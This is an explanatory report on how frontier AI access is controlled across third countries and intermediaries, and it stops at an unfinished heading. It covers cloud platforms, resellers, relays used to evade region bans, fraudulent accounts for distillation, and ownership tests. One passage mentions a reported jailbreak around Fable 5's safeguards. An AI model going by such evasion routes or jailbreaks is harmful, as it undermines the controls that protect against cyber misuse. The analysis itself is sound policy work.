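# Access controls on frontier AI models supplied through third countries and intermediaries

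## How a frontier model reaches customers abroad

Access controls on frontier AI models are the rules, contracts and checks by which developers and governments decide who may use the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at the time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, and models from OpenAI and Google. These American companies are providers, meaning they develop models and sell access to them, which they do in most of the world. They sell much of this access through intermediaries, which are cloud platforms, resellers and other companies that stand between the provider and the final user. Many intermediaries operate in third countries, which are neither the provider's home nor the target of the controls. Judging whether the weakest of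 these jurisdictions or intermediaries determines the security of the whole arrangement requires some knowledge of how access reaches users and who can see or stop it along the way.

### Hosted access and possession of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. The leading US providers therefore keep their weights private and sell hosted access. The customer's software uses an application programming interface (API) to send a prompt (the text of a request) over the internet to a server that holds the weights, and the server returns an answer. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes what crosses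 the border as access to a capability, not possession of the technology.

The most important difference for designing access controls is between hosted models and models whose weights are public. The operator of a hosted model can log a request, refuse it or close the account that sent it. In June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get export licenses before foreigners could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off all users of both models. Access to Fable came back on July 1, according to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review. Nobody could cut off all users of a model whose weights are already public, because the copies can't be recalled. The same analysis gives the example of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June with open weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and pass on the files.

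When a cloud platform hosts a US model, a copy of the weights may well be running in a foreign data center, so Reddie's claim that the weights never leave US territory is probably too strong. AWS's *Data protection* describes how Amazon copies a provider's software into accounts that Amazon owns, one per provider in each region where its model service runs, and some of those regions are outside the United States. Amazon would still control a copy held abroad. Cutting off access doesn't remove the answers a customer has already received, and with enough of them the customer can train its own model.

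The National Law Review analysis cites evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, who put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a US model some six months older. If those estimates are right, denying a rival hosted access to any one model is useful for a matter of months. The lag might be longer if access were harder to get, since US companies attribute some of the catching up to that access.

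### One request, four routes

Suppose a software developer in Jakarta wants Claude to check some code. Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia, so the developer's location doesn't prevent access. The request can take any of four routes, and the parties along them differ in what they know and can do.

| Route | Contract | Who knows the user | Who handles the prompts | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
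| Direct account | Developer and Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Cloud platform | Developer and platform, plus Anthropic's terms | Platform; Anthropic if it asks | Platform | Platform or Anthropic |
| Authorized reseller | Developer and reseller, plus the terms of platform and Anthropic | Reseller; others as its contracts require | Platform, and the reseller if it runs the customer's system | Reseller, platform or Anthropic |
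| Relay | None with Anthropic | At most the relay operator | Relay operator, then whoever hosts the model | Relay operator; the provider or platform can close only the accounts behind the relay |

The simplest case is a direct account. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer in Indonesia contracts with Anthropic, PBC, the American company, while European customers contract with an Irish one. The customer accepts Anthropic's list of supported regions and agrees to cooperate with Anthropic's identity checks. It may not resell the service without approval, or give access to people and countries that US law excludes. Anthropic can suspend the account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these terms, and can terminate immediately if it concludes the law forbids the sale.

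Even so, Anthropic knows only about its direct customers. The terms allow a customer to build Claude into products for its own users, so the Jakarta developer's app might serve thousands of people who have no account with Anthropic. The person who opened an account is also not always the person who uses it. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng traced brokers who paid Indonesians roughly a dollar or two per job to register and verify accounts for customers in China. To Anthropic, such an account appears to belong to an Indonesian customer.

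A cloud platform rents out computing power and models made by other companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service, and Google offers it through Vertex AI. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is still the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses it accepts Anthropic's terms, including the rules on regions and resale. But the customer has an account with AWS and pays AWS, since Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* direct customers to pay the platform. Anthropic has a contractual right to ask who the customer is, but it would first need some reason to ask.

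Anthropic will seldom find that reason in the prompts, because it normally does not receive them. Its terms state that its technology gives it no access to what customers do on Bedrock or Vertex, except for "Covered Models", a category it can apply to chosen models and whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review. AWS changed its own practice during 2026. In June, an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* required customers to let AWS share their data with the provider before they could use Fable 5. Under the October version, AWS no longer shares the data. It keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does any human review itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated checks run over all stored Fable traffic, that AWS staff may read what the checks flag, and that some enterprise customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Claude models older than Fable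 5 carry no such requirement. Anthropic therefore reserves a right to review data that, according to AWS, it cannot currently exercise on Bedrock. If a customer spread suspicious work across Bedrock, Vertex and a direct account, no single company would be monitoring all of it. AWS can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or merely fails to answer its questions.

When a customer buys through an authorized reseller, at least one more company joins the chain. In *Bringing Anthropic's Claude to the channel through AWS*, the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor announced an agreement that lets the dealers it supplies offer Claude from the Bedrock catalogue through AWS's resale programs. A sale to a customer in Jakarta might then involve Anthropic, AWS, a distributor and a local dealer. The customer's prompts still go to Bedrock, where AWS handles them as before. But presumably the dealer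 is now the company that knows the customer, because it finds them, takes the order and sends the invoice. Private contracts determine how much of this information the dealer reports to the companies above it in the chain.

The word "partner" covers several different arrangements. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* requires partners to obey US export law but gives them no right to resell. Sarana AI's *Sarana Named an OpenAI Select Partner* (2026) announced the Jakarta company's place in an OpenAI program for partners that build, sell and deliver AI systems. Sarana also operates such systems inside its customers' own cloud environments, and a firm that does this may see prompts that a firm that only handles billing would not. Local companies also sell consumer subscriptions. Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia* reported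 that the Indonesian mobile carrier Telkomsel sells a ChatGPT plan with mobile data for 50,000 rupiah, about three dollars.

The last route is the relay, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes it as an overseas server that takes a user's request, forwards it through an account registered elsewhere and returns the answer. Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter also forward requests, but under agreements with providers. A developer in Jakarta would want a relay only for the price, which Qian found could be as low as a tenth of the official one. The typical customer is in mainland China, where Anthropic does not sell. That customer has no contract with Anthropic and pays the relay's operator, who can read and store every prompt and answer. When a relay forwards a request honestly, Anthropic still receives the text and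 can refuse it, but it sees the relay's account and internet address instead of the user's. Saying that providers lose track of the user is therefore more exact than Qian's claim that they lose control over the running of the model. Anthropic can close the relay's account, but according to Qian the operator can replace it within hours.

It is hard to say how much frontier access leaks out this way. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Many relays also do not supply the models they advertise. Qian cites researchers at CISPA, a German center for information security, who audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution of models. What the relays sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test where the real model scored almost 84%. The number of relays is therefore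 a poor measure of how many people in China use the models that the controls protect.

### Why anyone restricts access

The June 2026 order arose from concern about cyber attacks. Reddie recounts that Amazon had told US officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5. Anthropic complied but pointed out that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If true, this means that restricting the newest model removed only part of the danger. The concern about biological weapons is similar, but the evidence is weaker. Qian argues that any method that gets a blocked programmer past the controls would also work for a terrorist. Her argument is structural, and she reports no such case.

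Military use is the older reason. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, has described its October 2022 controls on sales to China as limits on chips "critical for military advantage", and the same argument can be made about models trained on such chips. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) makes a version of it, arguing that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. For that reason, Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to cover companies based on who owns them, as well as where they are.

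Customers can also use a model for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. This is one competitor's accusation against another. The average was fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, so individual accounts may not have stood out. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026. Qian thinks that it and Anthropic mistakenly see the relay trade as something a few Chinese laboratories designed, when most of its customers are students, programmers and small firms who want a better tool. Both accounts could be right, since a laboratory can buy from the same market as everyone else.

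These worries concern different people. A cyber criminal may be an American in the United States. The worry about military use concerns certain states and the companies they can compel, while distillation is a threat from any competitor, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers everywhere from using Claude to train competing models. A nationality check therefore helps somewhat against military use but does almost nothing about cyber crime. Restricting access also has drawbacks. At the G7 summit in June 2026, according to the National Law Review analysis, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch models off overnight, this would hurt both the economies that build on them and the companies that sell them.

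### The legal vocabulary

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military applications. Where the EAR require a license, the seller must get permission from BIS first. Sending a controlled item out of the United States, such as chips from California to Jakarta, is an export. Shipping those chips on to Shenzhen is a reexport, and handing them to another company in Jakarta is an in-country transfer. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, as well as any company organized under foreign law. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so showing it to an Indonesian engineer in a San Francisco office can raise the same licensing question as sending it to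 a customer in Jakarta.

All of these terms appear in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 26, 2026, quoted by Reddie, which eased the order on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for foreign employees. The terms fit a crate of chips or a file of weights well enough, but it is disputed whether they fit a prompt sent to a server and the answer sent back.

The EAR also sort countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the November 2026 rule that relies on this group reaches 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Indonesia is not in the group.

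The Pentagon's 1260H list, which also appears in news reports, names companies with likely ties to China's armed forces. It restricts what the Defense Department itself may buy, which affects the department's suppliers. It does not by itself forbid anyone to sell to the listed companies, although people often take it for a blacklist. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the list. The Atlantic Council, citing the Financial Times, notes that OpenAI and Google have nonetheless supplied AI services to the three companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, and that US export law did not restrict those subsidiaries in the AI category.

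The main turning points in US controls and provider policy so far:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts China's access to advanced computing chips and to the means of making them.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement for the weights of advanced closed models.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic bars companies that are majority-owned from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate.
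- **June 2026:** the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain licenses before foreign persons use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
- **November 2026:** BIS releases the remote access rule, which, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, extends chip controls to computing power rented out by foreign data centers and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

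## How one weak route affects the whole system

A customer whom Anthropic would refuse can try to get access through a cloud platform, a reseller, a subsidiary abroad or a relay. This is why people often claim that the weakest jurisdiction or intermediary determines how secure the whole system is. The Atlantic Council argues for a version of this claim by comparing AI models to commercial spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to extend export controls to spyware, but some states never joined the agreement and others enforced it loosely. Vendors responded by moving. After export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market. The analogy is imperfect because the spyware vendors wanted to make the forbidden sales, whereas Anthropic wants to prevent them, and with AI models it is mostly the buyers who look for weaker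 routes.

### Checks in series, routes in parallel

A barred applicant has to get past every check along a route. Suppose a reseller stops 80% of barred applicants and the cloud platform behind it, checking separately, stops 80% of those who reach it. Of every 100 barred applicants, 20 get past the reseller and 4 of those get past the platform. In general, the share that gets through is the product of the pass rates at each check.

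This multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an applicant who has fooled the reseller is no more likely than anyone else to fool the platform. If the platform accepts the reseller's approvals without checking, 20 of the 100 get through. If it does so half the time, 12 get through. Even when both parties check carefully, they can make the same mistake if they rely on the same forged company record.

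*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that extra checks can make a system less reliable, because the people in it leave the work to each other. For instance, suppose a careful reseller working alone would let through 20 of 100 barred applicants. If the platform adds a second check and both relax, each stopping only half of the barred applicants it sees, 25 get through.

A barred applicant needs only one route to gain access. If one route admits 4% of barred applicants and another admits 30%, applicants who know this will take the second, and tightening the first from 4% to 1% won't stop any of them. If applicants chose between the two at random, the average pass rate would be 17%, and the same tightening would lower it to 15.5%. The weakest route therefore determines the system's pass rate only if applicants know which route it is. Brokers and relay operators presumably earn part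 of their money by knowing where the checks are weak.

An applicant can also try repeatedly. With a pass rate of *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 30%, an applicant who tries ten sellers has a 97% chance of passing at least once. But if all ten sellers consult the same list of barred companies and make the same errors, the chance stays at 30%. So it is better for the parties along one route to examine different evidence, and for sellers on different routes to share their refusals.

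In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested a real system of this kind. International rules require firms that set up companies to establish their clients' identities. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable shell company, one with no business of its own and no link to its real owner. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In their international sample, 8.4% of the approaches produced an offer with no request for identity documents, so a client would need about 12 approaches on average to get one. If the approaches were independent, a client would have a 58% chance of at least one such offer after ten approaches and a 97% chance after forty. An email costs almost nothing, so even a system that fails only once in twelve approaches does little to stop a patient client.

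Developed countries were the weakest group on average, which most people would not have guessed. The average number of approaches needed was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey or the Cayman Islands made an improper offer, while 41.5% of the American firms that replied in a separate US sample asked for no documents. Someone designing access controls who ranked third countries by reputation could easily misjudge which ones are weak.

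Stricter rules don't seem to have helped much. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had spent a decade tightening their laws. The number of approaches needed had gone from 11 to 10. The pool of firms had changed, so this is weak evidence of decline, but it is hard to read as improvement. Across jurisdictions, the rules on paper in 2010 accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in what firms did. Whether a partner country has a know-your-customer law is therefore a poor guide to whether its resellers check their customers.

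Closing some routes while leaving others open may push users towards the open ones. During the financial crisis, the G20 countries compelled tax havens to sign treaties for exchanging bank information. Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* found that tax evaders appeared to move deposits to havens that had no treaty with their country, and did not bring their money home, so the least compliant havens gained deposits. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relies on Korean and American press reports, describes a similar shift among resellers of Claude accounts. As US platforms tightened their checks, some resellers began to buy through enterprise contracts with Anthropic or AWS, signed by shell companies they had set up in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

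### The weakest route differs by user

Pass rates don't include the cost of using a route. Moving a bank deposit is cheap, but setting up a foreign company to buy AI services takes money and time, and only some users will think it worthwhile. A simple model gives each route a fixed cost *F* and a further cost per dollar of use, where a dollar of use is the amount of service the provider sells for one dollar.

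Suppose a foreign subsidiary costs 20,000 dollars to set up and then pays the official price of 1.00 per dollar of use. A relay has no setup cost and charges 0.30, but using it exposes the customer's prompts to its operator. Let *k* be the harm from that exposure, valued in dollars per dollar of use. Suppose *k* is 0 for a hobbyist with nothing to hide and 1 for a laboratory whose prompts reveal its research.

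| User (invented figures) | Dollars of use | Cost through subsidiary | Cost through relay, including *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, *k* = 0 | 500 | 20,500 | 150 |
| Laboratory running a small trial, *k* = 1 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 26,000 |
| Laboratory at full scale, *k* = 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,300,000 |

The hobbyist takes the relay at any level of use. The laboratory prefers the subsidiary once its use exceeds 20,000 / (*k* − 0.70) dollars, which is about $66,700 when *k* is 1. If *k* were 0.8, the threshold would be $200,000, and if *k* were 0.70 or below, the relay would always be cheaper. The weakest route therefore differs between users.

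Closing one route may leave a whole group unaffected. If every relay disappeared, the hobbyist would probably give up, but the laboratory would continue at full scale through its subsidiary. If providers refused all such subsidiaries, the hobbyist would be unaffected and the laboratory would switch to relays. A million dollars of use would then cost the laboratory about 27% more, including the harm to its secrecy. That increase might not be enough to stop it.

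A provider can also make a barred customer pay the setup cost *F* repeatedly by closing its accounts. If Anthropic found and closed the subsidiary's account after every 50,000 dollars of use, and each replacement cost another 20,000, setup would add 0.40 per dollar of use. The subsidiary would then cost 1.40 per dollar of use, more than the relay's 1.30. If detection were slow and each account lasted for a million dollars of use, setup would add only 0.02, too little to change the laboratory's choice. Some companies have no setup cost because they already own a foreign subsidiary, as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent do in Singapore.

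Nobody has measured *k* in dollars, but there are good reasons to think it is above zero for many users. Each added service gives another operator access to prompts and to the data that an AI system's tools handle, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, and creates another place from which someone can steal them. A relay's customers may also be exposed to each other. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines how providers keep their customers' stored data apart. OpenAI separates it by organization, while Anthropic's own API separates it by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, and allows each organization at most 100 workspaces. A relay that served 1,000 customers through one Anthropic organization would have to put an average of ten in each workspace, and the provider could not keep those customers' data apart. Model substitution, for which *Real Money, Fake Models*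 (2026) also reports evidence, raises the real price too. If half the answers came from the wrong model, each genuine answer would cost 0.60 instead of 0.30.

### Why the weak links stay weak

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, explains why parties might tolerate a careless one that can undo everyone's work. It builds on work that Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983. In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to put into protecting a system, gains a value *v* if the system holds, and bears a cost *c* for each unit of effort. In the weakest-link case, protection depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. This case fits parallel routes that are each run by a different company, because barred applicants go to the least careful company.

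Nobody in this situation gains by trying harder than the least careful party, since the extra effort protects nothing. Varian concludes that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. As an invented example, suppose that effort *x* stops a share 1 − e⁻ˣ of barred applicants. A party with benefit *v* and cost *c*, acting for itself, then chooses to stop a share 1 − *c*/*v*. A provider with *v* = 100 and *c* = 1 would choose to stop 99%, but a reseller with *v* = 2 and the same cost would choose 50%. When each controls a separate route, the best outcome they reach without coordination is 50%. The effort that is best for both together would stop 98%. An additional reseller can lower the minimum but not raise it, so Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, at least where the parties' costs differ.

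The problem arises because the parties differ. In Varian's model, identical parties in a weakest-link system choose the effort that is best for all, however many they are. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports this prediction, since participants left the work to others least often when the smallest contribution decided the result. But those participants shared in the benefit, while a reseller may lose money by enforcing access controls. If it earns $10,000 from a barred customer and thinks it has a one-in-fifty chance of being caught, any penalty below $500,000 leaves the sale profitable on average.

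Along a single route, the parties' efforts add up, so one careful party can make up for a careless one. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then does all the checking, even if another party could do it at lower cost. The reseller could check cheaply because it knows the customer, while the provider would have to investigate from a distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that effort costs the provider 20 per unit instead of 1. The provider would then stop only 80% of barred applicants. Since that is already more than the 50% the reseller wants, the reseller would do nothing. The best arrangement for both together would be for the reseller to do all the checking and stop 99%.

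Varian recommends correcting this with a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay for the damage. Strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careful, doesn't work in general for a weakest-link system. One likely reason is that a party that expects full compensation has no motive to take care, and such a system needs everyone to take care. A negligence rule is hard to apply to model access because someone must be able to tell afterward how careful a reseller was.

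The shell company experiment offers some evidence on whether penalties affect intermediaries. When emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, the share of approaches that brought an offer requiring no documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. In the international sample, Findley and colleagues found no significant effect from mentioning penalties connected with the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the rules. The tax authority is nearer and can punish a firm directly. Firms were less careful when offered extra money to skip the checks, and the share of approaches that met a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

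Host countries have mixed incentives too. Singapore is a well-documented case, although the evidence concerns chips more than hosted models. In The Straits Times' *S'pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong calls Chinese companies a "tremendous plus" that brings technology and jobs. Singapore receives those benefits, while any military harm from diverted technology would fall largely on other countries. But Singapore also has a reputation to protect. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* quotes Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, on the roughly 6,000 US companies in Singapore and the new activities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have announced there. A government that wants to keep them has a reason to act against diversion even if it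 doesn't share Washington's fears.

Even a willing host government may lack the information it needs to act. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but companies used only 1% of the chips there, according to 2025 statistics in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong said that his government can track the chips inside the country but not those sold through Singapore and used elsewhere. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports his complaint that the United States had not given Singapore all the information it had asked for. He also said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, though it will help the United States do so. Hosted access could be even harder for a host government to track, because nothing passes through customs.

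In November 2026 the United States began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion, according to The Standard's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs*. In Varian's terms, this raises *v* for the host governments, because their own industries now bear some of the harm when controls fail. Wong offered to facilitate American checks within a day, but Singapore had already done so for one company in June 2025, so the new rule doesn't fully explain his offer. The rule also burdens companies there and in the other four countries that have diverted no chips.

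### What a weak route can carry

For some dangers, what matters is whether a barred user can get in at all, because a criminal might need only a few answers from a model. Distillation needs millions, and a route that easily admits one person may be unable to carry that much traffic. According to DT Next, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using around 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, the same work would have taken 160,000 accounts. At the dollar or two that brokers paid Indonesians per job, registering them might cost no more than about 320,000 dollars, which a large laboratory could afford. Finding that many people and payment methods without creating a visible pattern would probably be harder.

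Varian's model of attack and defense leads to a similar conclusion. If protection costs the defender little relative to the value of what it protects, and an attack costs the attacker a lot relative to the gain, the attacker gives up even though the defense is imperfect. A provider can therefore deter many users without closing every route, if the remaining routes are expensive enough, unreliable enough or likely enough to expose the user.

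Recent reporting suggests that partial controls have slowed some large users. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A single anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot AI, a rival, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, but this is a forecast and concerns a different control. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and says it performs as well as models around three or four times its size, so a late release doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss of capability. Still, if Chinese models trail the frontier by about eight months, as the NIST evaluators estimated for one of them, a delay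 of even a few months would add noticeably to the gap.

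## Deciding who is barred: location, ownership and nationality

Suppose a technology company in Shanghai owns a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary asks a US provider for access to its best model. Some of the subsidiary's engineers are Chinese citizens and others are Singaporean. The provider sells in Singapore but not in China, so it first has to decide which country the customer belongs to. The answer depends on whether it goes by the subsidiary's location, its ownership or the nationality of its engineers.

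### Five possible tests

| Test | Evidence needed | Whom it misses | Whom it bars needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user sits | Internet address, billing and phone details | Users in China behind a relay or a virtual private network (VPN); a barred company's staff abroad | Foreign visitors to China |
| Where the company is registered | Extract from a company register | Foreign subsidiaries and shell companies | Foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries |
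| Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | The chain of ownership, and where the top company's managers work | Parents that move their headquarters; joint ventures with no single parent | Subsidiaries that pass nothing to the parent |
| Who owns more than half | Shareholder registers at every tier | Owners who keep control with a smaller stake or through a nominee | Firms whose Chinese owners are only investors |
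| The individual's nationality | Passport or identity card for every user | Other nationals who work for a barred company | Emigrants with no tie to the Chinese state |

The Singapore subsidiary passes the location and registration tests but fails the headquarters and ownership tests. Under a nationality test, its Singaporean engineers could use the model but their Chinese colleagues could not, although any of them could send the model's answers to Shanghai. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used a version of the nationality test, while BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power used the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

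Every request arrives with an internet address, so a provider can check a user's location with almost no effort. Users can evade the check almost as easily with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Ownership is much harder to check. The provider needs the customer's shareholder register, then the register of each company listed in it, and so on up to the company at the top, and some countries don't publish these registers. In the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, BIS concedes that this takes more time and money than looking up a name on a list, especially when the company at the top is privately held. BIS expects sellers to cope because they already do similar work for the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. Banks probably do, but a provider that signs up developers online in a few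 minutes may have no system for it.

A provider can also apply several tests and refuse anyone who fails any of them. This closes some gaps but causes more needless refusals. A provider that used all five tests would refuse a Chinese citizen who works for a bank in London and a German engineer visiting Shanghai for a week.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google allow

Anthropic combines a location test with an ownership test. Its commercial terms apply its list of supported regions to its customers and to the users of whatever those customers build. The September 2025 ownership ban covers organizations controlled from an unsupported region. According to Anthropic's announcement, this "includes" entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Because of the word "includes", Anthropic could also refuse a firm with a 40% Chinese owner if it concluded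 that the owner was in control. But the announcement doesn't explain what would count as control below 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the ban also applies to organizations that reach Claude through cloud services. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, partly because US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market.

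OpenAI told the Financial Times in July 2026 that it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," OpenAI said. It seems to have meant the nationality of companies, since the question concerned corporate customers. The reported statement gives no ownership threshold and doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses among Chinese-owned companies.

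Google told the newspaper that it offers its AI services in Hong Kong and Singapore under a usage policy that forbids distillation. According to 최's Korean account of the investigation, *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*, Google also conceded that geographic limits on sales are not enough to prevent distillation. Anthropic also forbids the training of competing models, but Google relies on this rule for customers whom Anthropic would refuse outright.

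Anthropic's ownership test requires evidence about the customer, which a provider can collect before selling access. OpenAI and Google depend more on evidence about what the customer does, which exists only after access has begun. The provider or a cloud platform then has to examine the traffic, and a customer that breaks the rules keeps the answers it has already received.

### Lawful sales and broken contracts

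On July 9, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold AI models to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both providers confirmed the sales. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explains that the sales were lawful because current US rules restrict access from China but don't broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of firms on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

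After the newspaper began its inquiries, OpenAI said it had cut off API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Alibaba is challenging its place on the 1260H list in a US court and calls the listing "arbitrary and capricious". The News International's report includes no reply from Baidu or Tencent.

Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the problem is that the sales are legal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, told the Financial Times that companies headquartered in China shouldn't get the most advanced models anywhere in the world. He was in effect asking Washington to adopt a headquarters test. Anthropic already enforces a similar test by contract, but its contracts bind only its own customers.

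About a week earlier, the Financial Times had reported a different kind of case. According to the Free Press Journal, the Chinese payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions accessed through VPNs. Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. These practices reportedly broke no US or Chinese law, but they breached Anthropic's terms.

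Anthropic replied that it explicitly prohibits access from China and works with its partners to find and ban accounts that violate its policies. It also said it was the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI's and Google's answers a week later were consistent with this claim. The Free Press Journal's account contains no response from Ant or ByteDance. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also reported the two cases but relied on the same investigation, so the article does not independently confirm them.

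The two sets of cases need different remedies. OpenAI and Google knew who their customers were and chose to sell to them, so only a new law or company policy could have stopped those sales, not better identity checks. Anthropic had already decided not to sell to companies like Ant and ByteDance but had difficulty recognizing them.

An ownership test would presumably have blocked Ant's corporate accounts if Anthropic had looked up who owned the Singapore entity. It would not have blocked the ByteDance engineers, because it applies to companies and they held personal subscriptions under Anthropic's consumer terms. If they paid with their own cards and were later reimbursed, their employer's name might not have appeared in Anthropic's records. The location test did apply to anyone working in China, but users can get around it with a VPN.

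Breaking the contract also costs the customer less than breaking export law might cost the seller. The customer may lose its account, but Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability for damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that had spent $200,000 on Claude in that period would owe at most $200,000, even if the answers were worth more to it. The limit doesn't apply to certain third-party claims that the customer must cover. Under export law the seller is liable, and according to the Federal Register that liability is strict, so a seller can be liable without knowing that it sold to a restricted company. Strict liability gives the seller a much stronger reason to investigate its customers.

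OpenAI and Google, American companies subject to American law, decided to sell, and Singapore had no rule to enforce against the sales, so it would be wrong to call Singapore the weak jurisdiction. A Chinese firm that will accept any frontier model needs only one provider willing to sell to it, so Anthropic's refusal only sends it elsewhere. Anthropic's ban still makes Claude harder to get. That may matter, since Ant and ByteDance staff apparently wanted Claude enough to work around the ban even though at least some Chinese-owned companies could buy openly from OpenAI or Google.

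### Counting who owns more than half

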